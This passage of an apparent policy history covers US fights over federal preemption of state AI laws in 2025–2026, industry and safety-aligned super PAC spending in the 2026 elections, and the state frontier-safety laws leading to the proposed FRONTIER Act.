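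Amodei argued that a moratorium without a plan for federal action would be "the worst of both worlds", because neither the states nor Washington would have a policy. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* summarises his alternative as a federal transparency standard. Developers of the most powerful models would have to adopt and publish policies for testing them, and disclose what they had done to make a model safe before releasing it. The standard could supersede state laws once Congress adopted it.

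Amodei therefore opposed preemption only if it came before federal rules, which might never follow. His standard would have added little burden for Anthropic, which already published most of this information, and it was much less demanding than the compulsory outside tests Anthropic had asked for in 2023. But it would have been legally binding, whereas OpenAI had proposed a voluntary arrangement to the White House in March.

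### What each company did

Bloomberg reported on 1 July that the moratorium had been the top priority for big technology companies including Microsoft and Meta (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025)). The companies themselves said much less in public. A week earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) had reported that they mostly left the fight to trade associations.

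On 18 June, the Financial Times reported that Chip Pickering, a former congressman who runs the trade association INCOMPAS, was lobbying the Senate for the ten-year ban on behalf of members including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI* reports that none of the four would comment to the newspaper.

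However, membership of an association is poor evidence of what a company wants. In March another group, TechNet, had proposed a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models, to last until Congress adopted national standards. Its members included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, but also Anthropic. The INCOMPAS report is stronger evidence because it names the companies Pickering was lobbying for, and they did not distance themselves from him when they had the chance.

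Meta seems to have gone furthest. American Edge, a group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, said it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements supporting the moratorium. A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz fought state safety laws most aggressively, and that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were "pretty tame" by comparison.

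Microsoft commented publicly but cautiously. Fred Humphries, its head of US government affairs, told Bloomberg that the country could not have 50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security. At Cruz's hearing, Smith had spoken favourably of "giving the country time". OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who had signed the company's March submission, supported preemption in a LinkedIn post.

| Company | What it said in public | What others did on its behalf |
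|---|---|---|
| Meta | Declined to comment to the Financial Times | INCOMPAS lobbied for the ban; American Edge, which Meta has funded, advertised for it |
| Microsoft | Warned of 50 conflicting approaches; Smith favoured giving the country time | INCOMPAS lobbied for the ban |
| Google | Declined to comment to the Financial Times | INCOMPAS lobbied for the ban |
| Amazon | Declined to comment to the Financial Times | INCOMPAS lobbied for the ban |
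| OpenAI | Altman wanted one light-touch federal approach; Lehane supported preemption | TechNet, of which it was a member, had proposed a narrower moratorium |
| Anthropic | Amodei opposed the ban and proposed a federal standard | TechNet, of which it was also a member, took a different line |
| xAI | Obsolete reports no position; people were trying to persuade Musk to take one | Nothing reported by Obsolete |

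An anonymous technology lobbyist explained the reticence to Obsolete by calling the provision a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, a less experienced player that asked for what it wanted. The lobbyist said the larger companies all wanted it too but feared that asking would look greedy. This account may be self-serving, since it puts little blame on the big companies. It does fit their public behavior, as well as a Politico report from May that industry representatives disagreed about how strong federal rules should be and that "nobody quite knows what to ask for".

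Investors and other industries supported the moratorium more openly. Marc Andreessen shared posts in favour of it, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, called it "absolutely critical". Cruz's committee also collected endorsements from associations of manufacturers and retailers (Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*). Businesses that only use AI had their own reasons to dislike state rules, so support went well beyond the frontier developers.

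### The Senate ties the ban to broadband money

Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd Rule bars provisions from such a bill if they have no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one. A plain ban on enforcing state laws would probably have violated that rule.

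On 5 June Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal broadband money. His committee would add $500 million to the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which was set up to bring fast internet to places without it. A state that wanted a share of the new money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. Cruz called this a "temporary pause" and insisted that it was voluntary (Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*).

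Whether the provision was voluntary depended on which money a state could lose. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee argued that one version of the text froze the whole $42.45 billion until states complied, even if they wanted none of the new funds. Utah, for instance, could have lost access to $317 million already allocated to it. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd Rule, approved the provision on 21 June, to the surprise of lobbyists on both sides, then reopened the question five days later. Cruz revised the text again.

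Obsolete interpreted the revision to mean that a state would risk its older funding only if it accepted some of the new funding. But Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in a 26 June memo that a court would most likely apply the condition to all $42.45 billion, and they still considered the issue relevant to the 30 June text.

The rewrite also undermined the moratorium's purpose, because it put the least pressure on rich states such as California, whose laws worried the industry most. Montana and New York were due to receive similar amounts from BEAD, but Montana's share equalled 22% of its state budget and New York's only 0.3%. The states most likely to accept were often Republican and less inclined to regulate AI anyway. In the conservative Daily Signal, Cochrane and Fitzhenry (2025) complained that the plan would fail to restrain California while endangering conservative states' broadband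 funds. The plan would also have helped frontier developers little, since a single strict law in California could have kept most of the burden in place.

### The five-year compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had a particular reason to object, since her state had recently passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and to exempt general laws on matters such as online child safety, sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, image or voice.

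The exemption allowed such laws to address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden", according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. If a state required chatbots to check users' ages, for example, a company could argue in court that the checks were an undue burden, and the state might have to defend its law before it could safely enforce it. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, thought the wording would lead to litigation and fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Chilson disagreed, because the compromise also widened the exemption for general laws. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* reports that Cantwell criticized the provision as "Section 230 on steroids", after the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

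Blackburn withdrew from the deal late on 30 June, less than 24 hours after making it, and joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the whole provision. She told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy or deepfakes, "but you know who has passed it? It is our states."

### What the vote of 99 to 1 measured

Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. Cruz voted to strike his own proposal. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who also opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against striking it.

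The tally does not prove that almost nobody in the Senate wanted to block state AI laws, though people have often cited it as proof since then. Once Blackburn had changed sides, the moratorium was lost, and its supporters had nothing to gain from a recorded vote for it. Only the day before, Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025) had judged that Republicans were getting closer to keeping it.

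By a rough count, opponents appear to have had only just enough Republican support to remove the ban. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them had to join a united Democratic side, according to Axios' *State AI pause heads for Senate floor showdown* (2025). Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky had asked their leader to drop the ban, and Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the final amendment. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, opponents would have needed another Republican. Rick Scott of Florida and Kevin Cramer of North Dakota had both expressed concern. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had complained that ten years "might be a little long", but the compromise might have satisfied him.

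Cruz said afterwards that the measure could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. Nobody can know whether it would have passed, and "easily" seems doubtful because two or three other Republicans were wavering, but a majority for a five-year moratorium was within reach on 30 June. The House vote is also a poor measure of opinion on the moratorium, because representatives were voting on Trump's entire tax package.

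The episode showed that the moratorium's supporters could not count on united Republican support. It set the White House's technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, against a majority of Republican governors. Inside Privacy reports that Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, nevertheless promised to try again. By August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing both the White House and Congress for another attempt (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025)).

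### The defense bill

That attempt came in November, when House Republican leaders were considering whether to put preemption in the National Defense Authorization Act, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that published a report on the dangers of preemption. Congress passes this defence policy bill every year, and members often attach measures to it that would struggle to pass on their own.

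The defense bill is not subject to the Byrd Rule, so supporters could have written a plain ban with no broadband money attached. But the bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and supporters would have had to win over several Democrats when they had not secured all the Republicans. The final bill did not block state AI laws.

### The executive order of 11 December 2025

When Congress would not block state AI laws, Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed several federal agencies to make it harder for states to keep such laws, though the order itself could not override any of them.

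The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, that existing federal rules preempted it, or that it was otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to BEAD money left over from building networks. Other agencies were to consider withholding discretionary grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its AI laws while it received the money. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to work on federal standards or policies that might override state ones.

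Finally, the order directed Trump's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws. The bill was to exempt state laws on child safety, most rules on data centres, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions addressed some of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. But they applied only to the bill, not to the lawsuits or the funding conditions, so a state with a strict law on children's chatbots still risked being sued or losing funding.

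Each of the tools had a legal weakness. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, although most of the farmers it affected were in other states. A plaintiff challenging a state AI law on interstate commerce grounds therefore needs to show more than out-of-state costs. Very little federal AI law existed to support preemption claims. An agency can impose only those conditions on a grant that Congress has authorised, and Congress had just declined to attach much the same condition to the same broadband programme.

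By late 2026 the order had achieved less than its supporters hoped. Colorado rewrote the law that the order had singled out for criticism, but it did so after xAI sued, and Polis had wanted changes long before the order. The FTC also had 90 days to issue its policy statement, but in July it was still asking for comments on one. States, including Illinois, kept legislating, though a little less than the year before. In March, House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the order. All 35 co-sponsors were Democrats (AIP's *Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards* (2026)), which suggests that Republicans who had defended their states against Congress were less willing to defend them against Trump.

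The threat may still have discouraged some legislators, but the companies apparently did not think the order was enough. In June 2026 their lobbyists were pressing Congress harder than before to deal with state and local laws, even though the chances of passing a bill that year were shrinking daily, according to *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* (2026), a news report posted by Senator Warren's office.

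## Pro-AI super PACs and the 2026 elections

In August 2025, less than two months after the Senate struck the moratorium on state AI laws, some of the industry's richest investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC with about $100 million in backing. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including on advertisements for or against a candidate, but may not give to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns.

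### Leading the Future

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*, lists the first backers: Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. The largest sums came from Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and from Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together.

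The group wants a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. At the launch, its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, complained of forces trying to "erect a patchwork of regulation". By June 2026, Vlasto was promising to support candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". The later wording sounds friendlier to regulation but does not specify what developers would have to do.

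Its model is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, for which Vlasto is also a spokesman. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. The method is to publicly raise a very large fund, support friendly candidates in both parties, and spend heavily against a few opponents. Other politicians then know they might face similar spending, so the fund can influence races where it spends nothing.

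Leading the Future raises money and passes much of it to two other super PACs. Think Big supports Democrats and American Mission supports Republicans, so a Democrat who looks up an ad's sponsor will find a committee that supports Democrats. Each of the two received $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors. By July the three super PACs had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats, $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*.

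### OpenAI and its president

News reports often treat this money as OpenAI's own. After the network's candidates did well in the first primaries of 2026, Axios ran the headline *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, OpenAI wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and had no employee-funded committee. It also wrote that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had any view into its operations.

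The denial does not mention nonprofits that can keep their donors secret. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) names OpenAI among the companies and individuals that together gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and such nonprofits. Both statements could be accurate if OpenAI gave only to nonprofits.

Some OpenAI employees were not satisfied with the distinction between the company and its president, and criticised the Brockmans' gift as an attempt by the leadership to block regulation, as Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, recounts from earlier press reports. Leading the Future had announced that the couple would give $50 million, but the second half, due in early 2026, never arrived. In June Brockman told staff in an internal message that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans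 to give more. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes the reversal to pressure from staff. In July a group of employees announced that they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given to Leading the Future.

### Meta's committees

Meta has set up its own political committees, aimed mainly at the states. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a tracker based on federal and state filings, lists four. Forge the Future works on state races in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow works on races in Illinois. The other two, American Tech Excellence with $45 million and META California with $20 million, were dormant when the tracker recorded them.

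Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million by then, most of it by 6 March, when *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026) put their spending at $1.6 million. That is small compared with the $65 million in reserve, but an unspent fund can still influence a legislator in Sacramento who is deciding whether to sponsor a bill. The choice of state races also makes sense for a company worried about state laws, since members of Congress do not vote on them.

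### Public First and Anthropic's money

A rival network, Public First, started a few months after Leading the Future. It too has an arm for each party. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads Defending Our Values. A third super PAC, also called Public First, raises money for both. A nonprofit, Public First Action, sits above all three and does not have to name its donors.

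Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026. The company said it hoped to promote policies including transparency rules for frontier developers, export controls on chips, and opposition to preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards" (Anthropic, 2026). Both networks therefore accept federal preemption under some conditions, but they disagree about what Congress would have to put in place first.

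In July, Anthropic gave another $20 million and wrote that neither this gift nor the earlier one could be used to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic, 2026). The February announcement had not mentioned this limit.

The limit's importance is debatable. By the end of June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only a quarter of that came from Anthropic. The nonprofit could therefore pay for election work with other donors' money, and it sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter alone. But if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's educational work, more of the other donors' money is available for elections. Outsiders cannot trace that money because they do not know who gave it.

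Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million. In April, Anthropic formed AnthroPAC, a conventional political action committee that can donate to candidates of both parties and is funded by voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 a year each (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)). Anthropic as a company was therefore formally more involved in electoral politics than OpenAI, although people associated with OpenAI gave far more to super PACs.

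### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future made one of the candidates, Alex Bores, its main target. Bores, a state assemblyman, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier developers. The industry had put more than $2.4 million into the race by early April, according to *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026).

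Leading the Future eventually spent a little over $8 million against him. Estimates of the money on his side vary more. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $19 million, but this covers several safety-minded super PACs, including Public First. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts $21.3 million for the two networks together, which would leave Public First with about $13 million.

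Sledge's figure fits the filings best. By Citation Needed's count, the Public First network had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats nationwide by July, and $1.6 million of that went to supporting Representative Valerie Foushee in North Carolina. That leaves at most $14 million for Bores. By all of these estimates, his supporters in the AI world heavily outspent his opponents in it.

In the early primaries in Texas, North Carolina and New York, the networks' groups ran advertisements on issues such as immigration and health care and rarely mentioned AI, according to Political Bytes (2026). NBC News Clone's *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, an adapted copy of an NBC News report, describes the same pattern. A committee that wants to defeat a candidate over AI policy will naturally campaign on whatever voters care about most, but winning this way would not show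 that voters agreed with it about AI.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June by a few thousand votes. Lasher, who won 39% of the vote, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

Leading the Future had spent $8 million to keep one supporter of the RAISE Act out of Congress, and the seat went to Lasher, who also supported it. It is not clear that the spending caused Bores's defeat. Lasher had been the favourite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC attacked him, and that the backlash raised his support (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). That may be partly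 right, but Calvin's explanation omits the millions of dollars that Public First spent promoting Bores.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". On this view, Leading the Future could succeed without Lasher as an ally if legislators elsewhere noticed the political risk of sponsoring a safety bill. They may have noticed, but they also saw Public First spend even more to defend a sponsor, and some were not deterred. On the same day in Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won his state Senate race after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He plans to keep working on the issue.

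### Why the totals differ

Published figures for AI money in the 2026 elections range from about $43 million to well over $200 million. Some sources count money raised and others money spent, and they define the "AI industry" differently. The lowest figure is from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money, cited in an NPR report on KERA News (2026). One of the highest is from White's *Election results*, a page of the Tech Influence Watch tracker that combines AI and cryptocurrency groups. Leading the Future published its own fundraising total in April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

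| Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $43.3 million | Spending by AI-focused super PACs on congressional races, by summer 2026 | KERA News |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main networks in the primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle | Stan |
| $112 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs on the general election alone | White |
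| More than $140 million | Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised by April | Axios |
| More than $180 million | Gifts by AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits | Campaign Legal Center |

The $79 million figure is the best measure of what AI groups spent to influence congressional elections. It excludes spending on state races, where Meta concentrated its efforts, and most of the nonprofits' spending on policy ads.

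Leading the Future announced a fundraising total of $140 million in April, but by July its three super PACs had reported raising only $75.8 million. The rest may have gone to the nonprofit, or the announced total may have included pledges such as the Brockmans' missing $25 million.

### The November results

The networks became more cautious after the New York primary. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites.

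Among competitive races, the network spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". If Stan's two figures cover the same spending, nearly half of the network's money for the general election went to this race.

In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan also reports, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the tally includes losing Republicans whom Public First itself had backed. Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many of these candidates would probably have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Andrews's nickname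 for Graham suggests that association with data centres was at least a liability. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank.

### What win rates can show

Before November, the same groups had looked strong. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Yet in March, Fortune (2026) had written that AI and cryptocurrency groups "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries. Since Jackson was the only Leading the Future candidate to lose, other groups' candidates must have suffered most of those defeats.

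Neither record is much evidence of influence. A committee can achieve a high win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway, and Kovacevich notes that AI groups mostly support incumbents. In spring 2026 Leading the Future promised $1.5 million to three Republicans running for reliably Republican seats in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. President Trump had already endorsed two of them (Fox News).

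Another problem is how trackers score races. Citation Needed's *Elections* counts a goal as achieved when a candidate the industry supported wins or one it opposed loses. By that rule, Bores's defeat was a success for Leading the Future, even though the rival who beat him had co-sponsored the same law. Success rates also depend on whether they are measured by seats or by money. In White's tally of the primaries for 88 seats, AI and cryptocurrency groups achieved their goal in 80, or 91%, but only 72% of their money went to the winning side, probably because they spent most where the outcome was in doubt.

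Close or crowded primaries are more informative. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission spent about $747,000 on Gober, a Texas Republican, nearly half of all ad spending on his behalf. He won the nomination in a crowded field. Foushee led by just over 1,000 votes after Public First spent $1.6 million. The money could have decided races like these, and the primary winner in a safe district usually goes to Congress. But nobody can observe how Gober or Foushee would have done without the spending.

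Win rates can also understate influence. Industry donors gave $108,887 directly to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader. Both held safe seats, so the donations make more sense as a way to gain goodwill with the people who decide which bills reach a vote than as an attempt to change who won. A better test of the spending would be whether members who received it vote differently on preemption from similar members who did not, but the new Congress has not yet held those votes.

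### What voters want

Polls help explain why the advertisements avoided the subject of AI, since a candidate would have gained little by campaigning openly for lighter rules. In a poll that Anthropic cited in February, 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI. An NBC News poll in March found that 57% of voters believed the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70% opposed building AI data centres in their area.

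But few people seem to vote on AI. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI had risen in importance more than any other but still ranked 29th, according to Rogelberg. A well-funded group could therefore win on other issues and then press for an AI policy that most voters would not have chosen. AI's low ranking also limits what Public First can achieve by telling voters that a candidate supports AI safety.

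Sam Altman told Politico in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working, a remark that made the headline of InoSMI's Russian translation, *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026). Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026) summarizes him as saying that political spending would not make the public feel better about AI, that many people in the industry would not listen, and that he no longer gave to any candidate. However, he was judging the money by its effect on public opinion. Andreessen and Horowitz may care more about whether Congress overrides state laws, and could consider the money well spent even if AI became less popular.

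The polls are less informative on that question. Someone who thinks the government is doing too little about AI might want California to pass stricter laws, or Congress to replace state laws with a strong federal one. A finding that 69% want more regulation is consistent with either view, but it is hard to reconcile with support for blocking state laws without replacing them.

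## From SB 53 to the FRONTIER Act: developers and binding rules, 2025 to 2026

California and New York enacted the first American safety laws for frontier developers while federal officials argued over whether states should regulate AI. Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act that December, shortly after President Trump's order against state AI laws. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315.

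### What the state laws require

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, also wrote SB 53. Like the earlier bill, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Such a company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks and how it protects its models' weights. It must also publish a report on each new model it releases. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

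New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's SB 53. The act now has the same revenue threshold as SB 53 and similar duties, but companies must report incidents within 72 hours. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

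AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

These laws are much lighter than SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their models, prepare to shut them down and withhold any that posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it has probably broken no law. California can now seek a penalty of at most $1 million for a single violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed about $10 million for the cheapest model it covered and more for models that cost more to train.

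SB 53 therefore works mainly through publicity. Outsiders can compare a developer's promises with its conduct and with its competitors' promises, and the state can punish a developer that breaks or misrepresents its own. Anthropic had proposed something similar in July 2024, but its proposal, unlike SB 53, included liability for catastrophes that a poor protocol helped cause.

### The developers' positions on SB 53

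On 12 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Newsom about "harmonized regulation". He asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI had already committed to both.

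The two alternatives differed in how much they required of developers. The European code is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act, and it includes safety frameworks and incident reports much like California's. An agreement with CAISI lets federal experts test a company's models, but it doesn't oblige the company to publish a framework, and nobody can fine the company for ignoring the results. If California had accepted such an agreement, a developer could have complied with a mandatory state law by joining a voluntary federal programme, much as OpenAI had proposed to the White House in March.

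Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. It still preferred a federal standard but expected the technology to advance before the federal government acted. It noted that the leading developers already published safety frameworks, and argued that a law would stop them from cutting back as competition grew. Anthropic gave up little by endorsing the bill, because it was already doing most of what the bill required. The argument can still be right, because a company can abandon a voluntary policy whenever a competitor gains by having none.

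Google, Microsoft and xAI said little in public about SB 53, while two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against it. Shortly before the final votes, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. They also allowed the state to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own, which gave OpenAI a small part of what Lehane had requested. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step and OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmony with federal rules.

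Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI opposed SB 53, while OpenAI lists it among the laws it has supported. Lehane's letter did not name the bill, and OpenAI never fought it as openly as it had fought SB 1047. But the exemption he requested would have left the law with little effect on OpenAI, so "supported" is accurate only for the company's position after the bill passed.

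### The White House framework and the June draft

On 20 March 2026 the White House followed up Trump's December order with a legislative framework that asked Congress to stop states from enforcing safety and discrimination restrictions, which put laws including SB 53 and the RAISE Act at risk. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the framework, while legislators in the states with the strongest AI laws objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

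Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered the states more in return. On 4 June, they and four colleagues, two from each party, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have protected whistleblowers and required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. The Secretary of Commerce could have set minimum standards, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), so a company could not have satisfied the law with an empty framework. SB 53 grants no comparable power.

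In exchange, the draft barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call reports that Trahan's office divided the affected laws into two groups, although the draft itself made no such distinction. California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law on watermarks would simply be preempted. The safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", which presumably meant that most of their requirements would survive as federal ones, which state attorneys general could still enforce.

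Brad Carson, who leads one of the Public First super PACs and is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that some legislators in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts feared for its consumer protections, including its data privacy laws.

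The draft exempted laws on the use and deployment of AI, so some of these fears were probably exaggerated. But development and use are hard to separate. A rule about which personal data a company may train on protects consumers' privacy but also regulates how the company builds a model. Companies would have had good reason to ask a court whether the exemption covered such a rule.

Trump had just signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The reviews soon looked less voluntary, because on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It did not let them return until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a de facto licensing system. It resembled the licence that OpenAI and Microsoft had wanted Congress to create in 2023, but lacked the published criteria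 they had wanted.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same six members introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. It sorts developers into tiers, and each tier has the duties of the ones below it. Anyone who has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

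The FRONTIER Act closes a gap in SB 53 by counting spending. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells little can train a leading model while staying below California's $500 million revenue threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be a large developer once its revenue passed $50 million.

The yearly audit checks whether a company complies with its own framework and the law. Companies in the top tier must also pass a harder test, in which an independent verification organisation, hired by the company and licensed by a new under secretary of commerce, judges whether their precautions are good enough. The Office of Rep. Trahan defines precautions as good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organisation would therefore have to weigh, say, faster drug research against a small chance of mass deaths, which no established method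 can do. The standard is also lenient in one respect, because a sufficiently useful model could pass while remaining quite dangerous.

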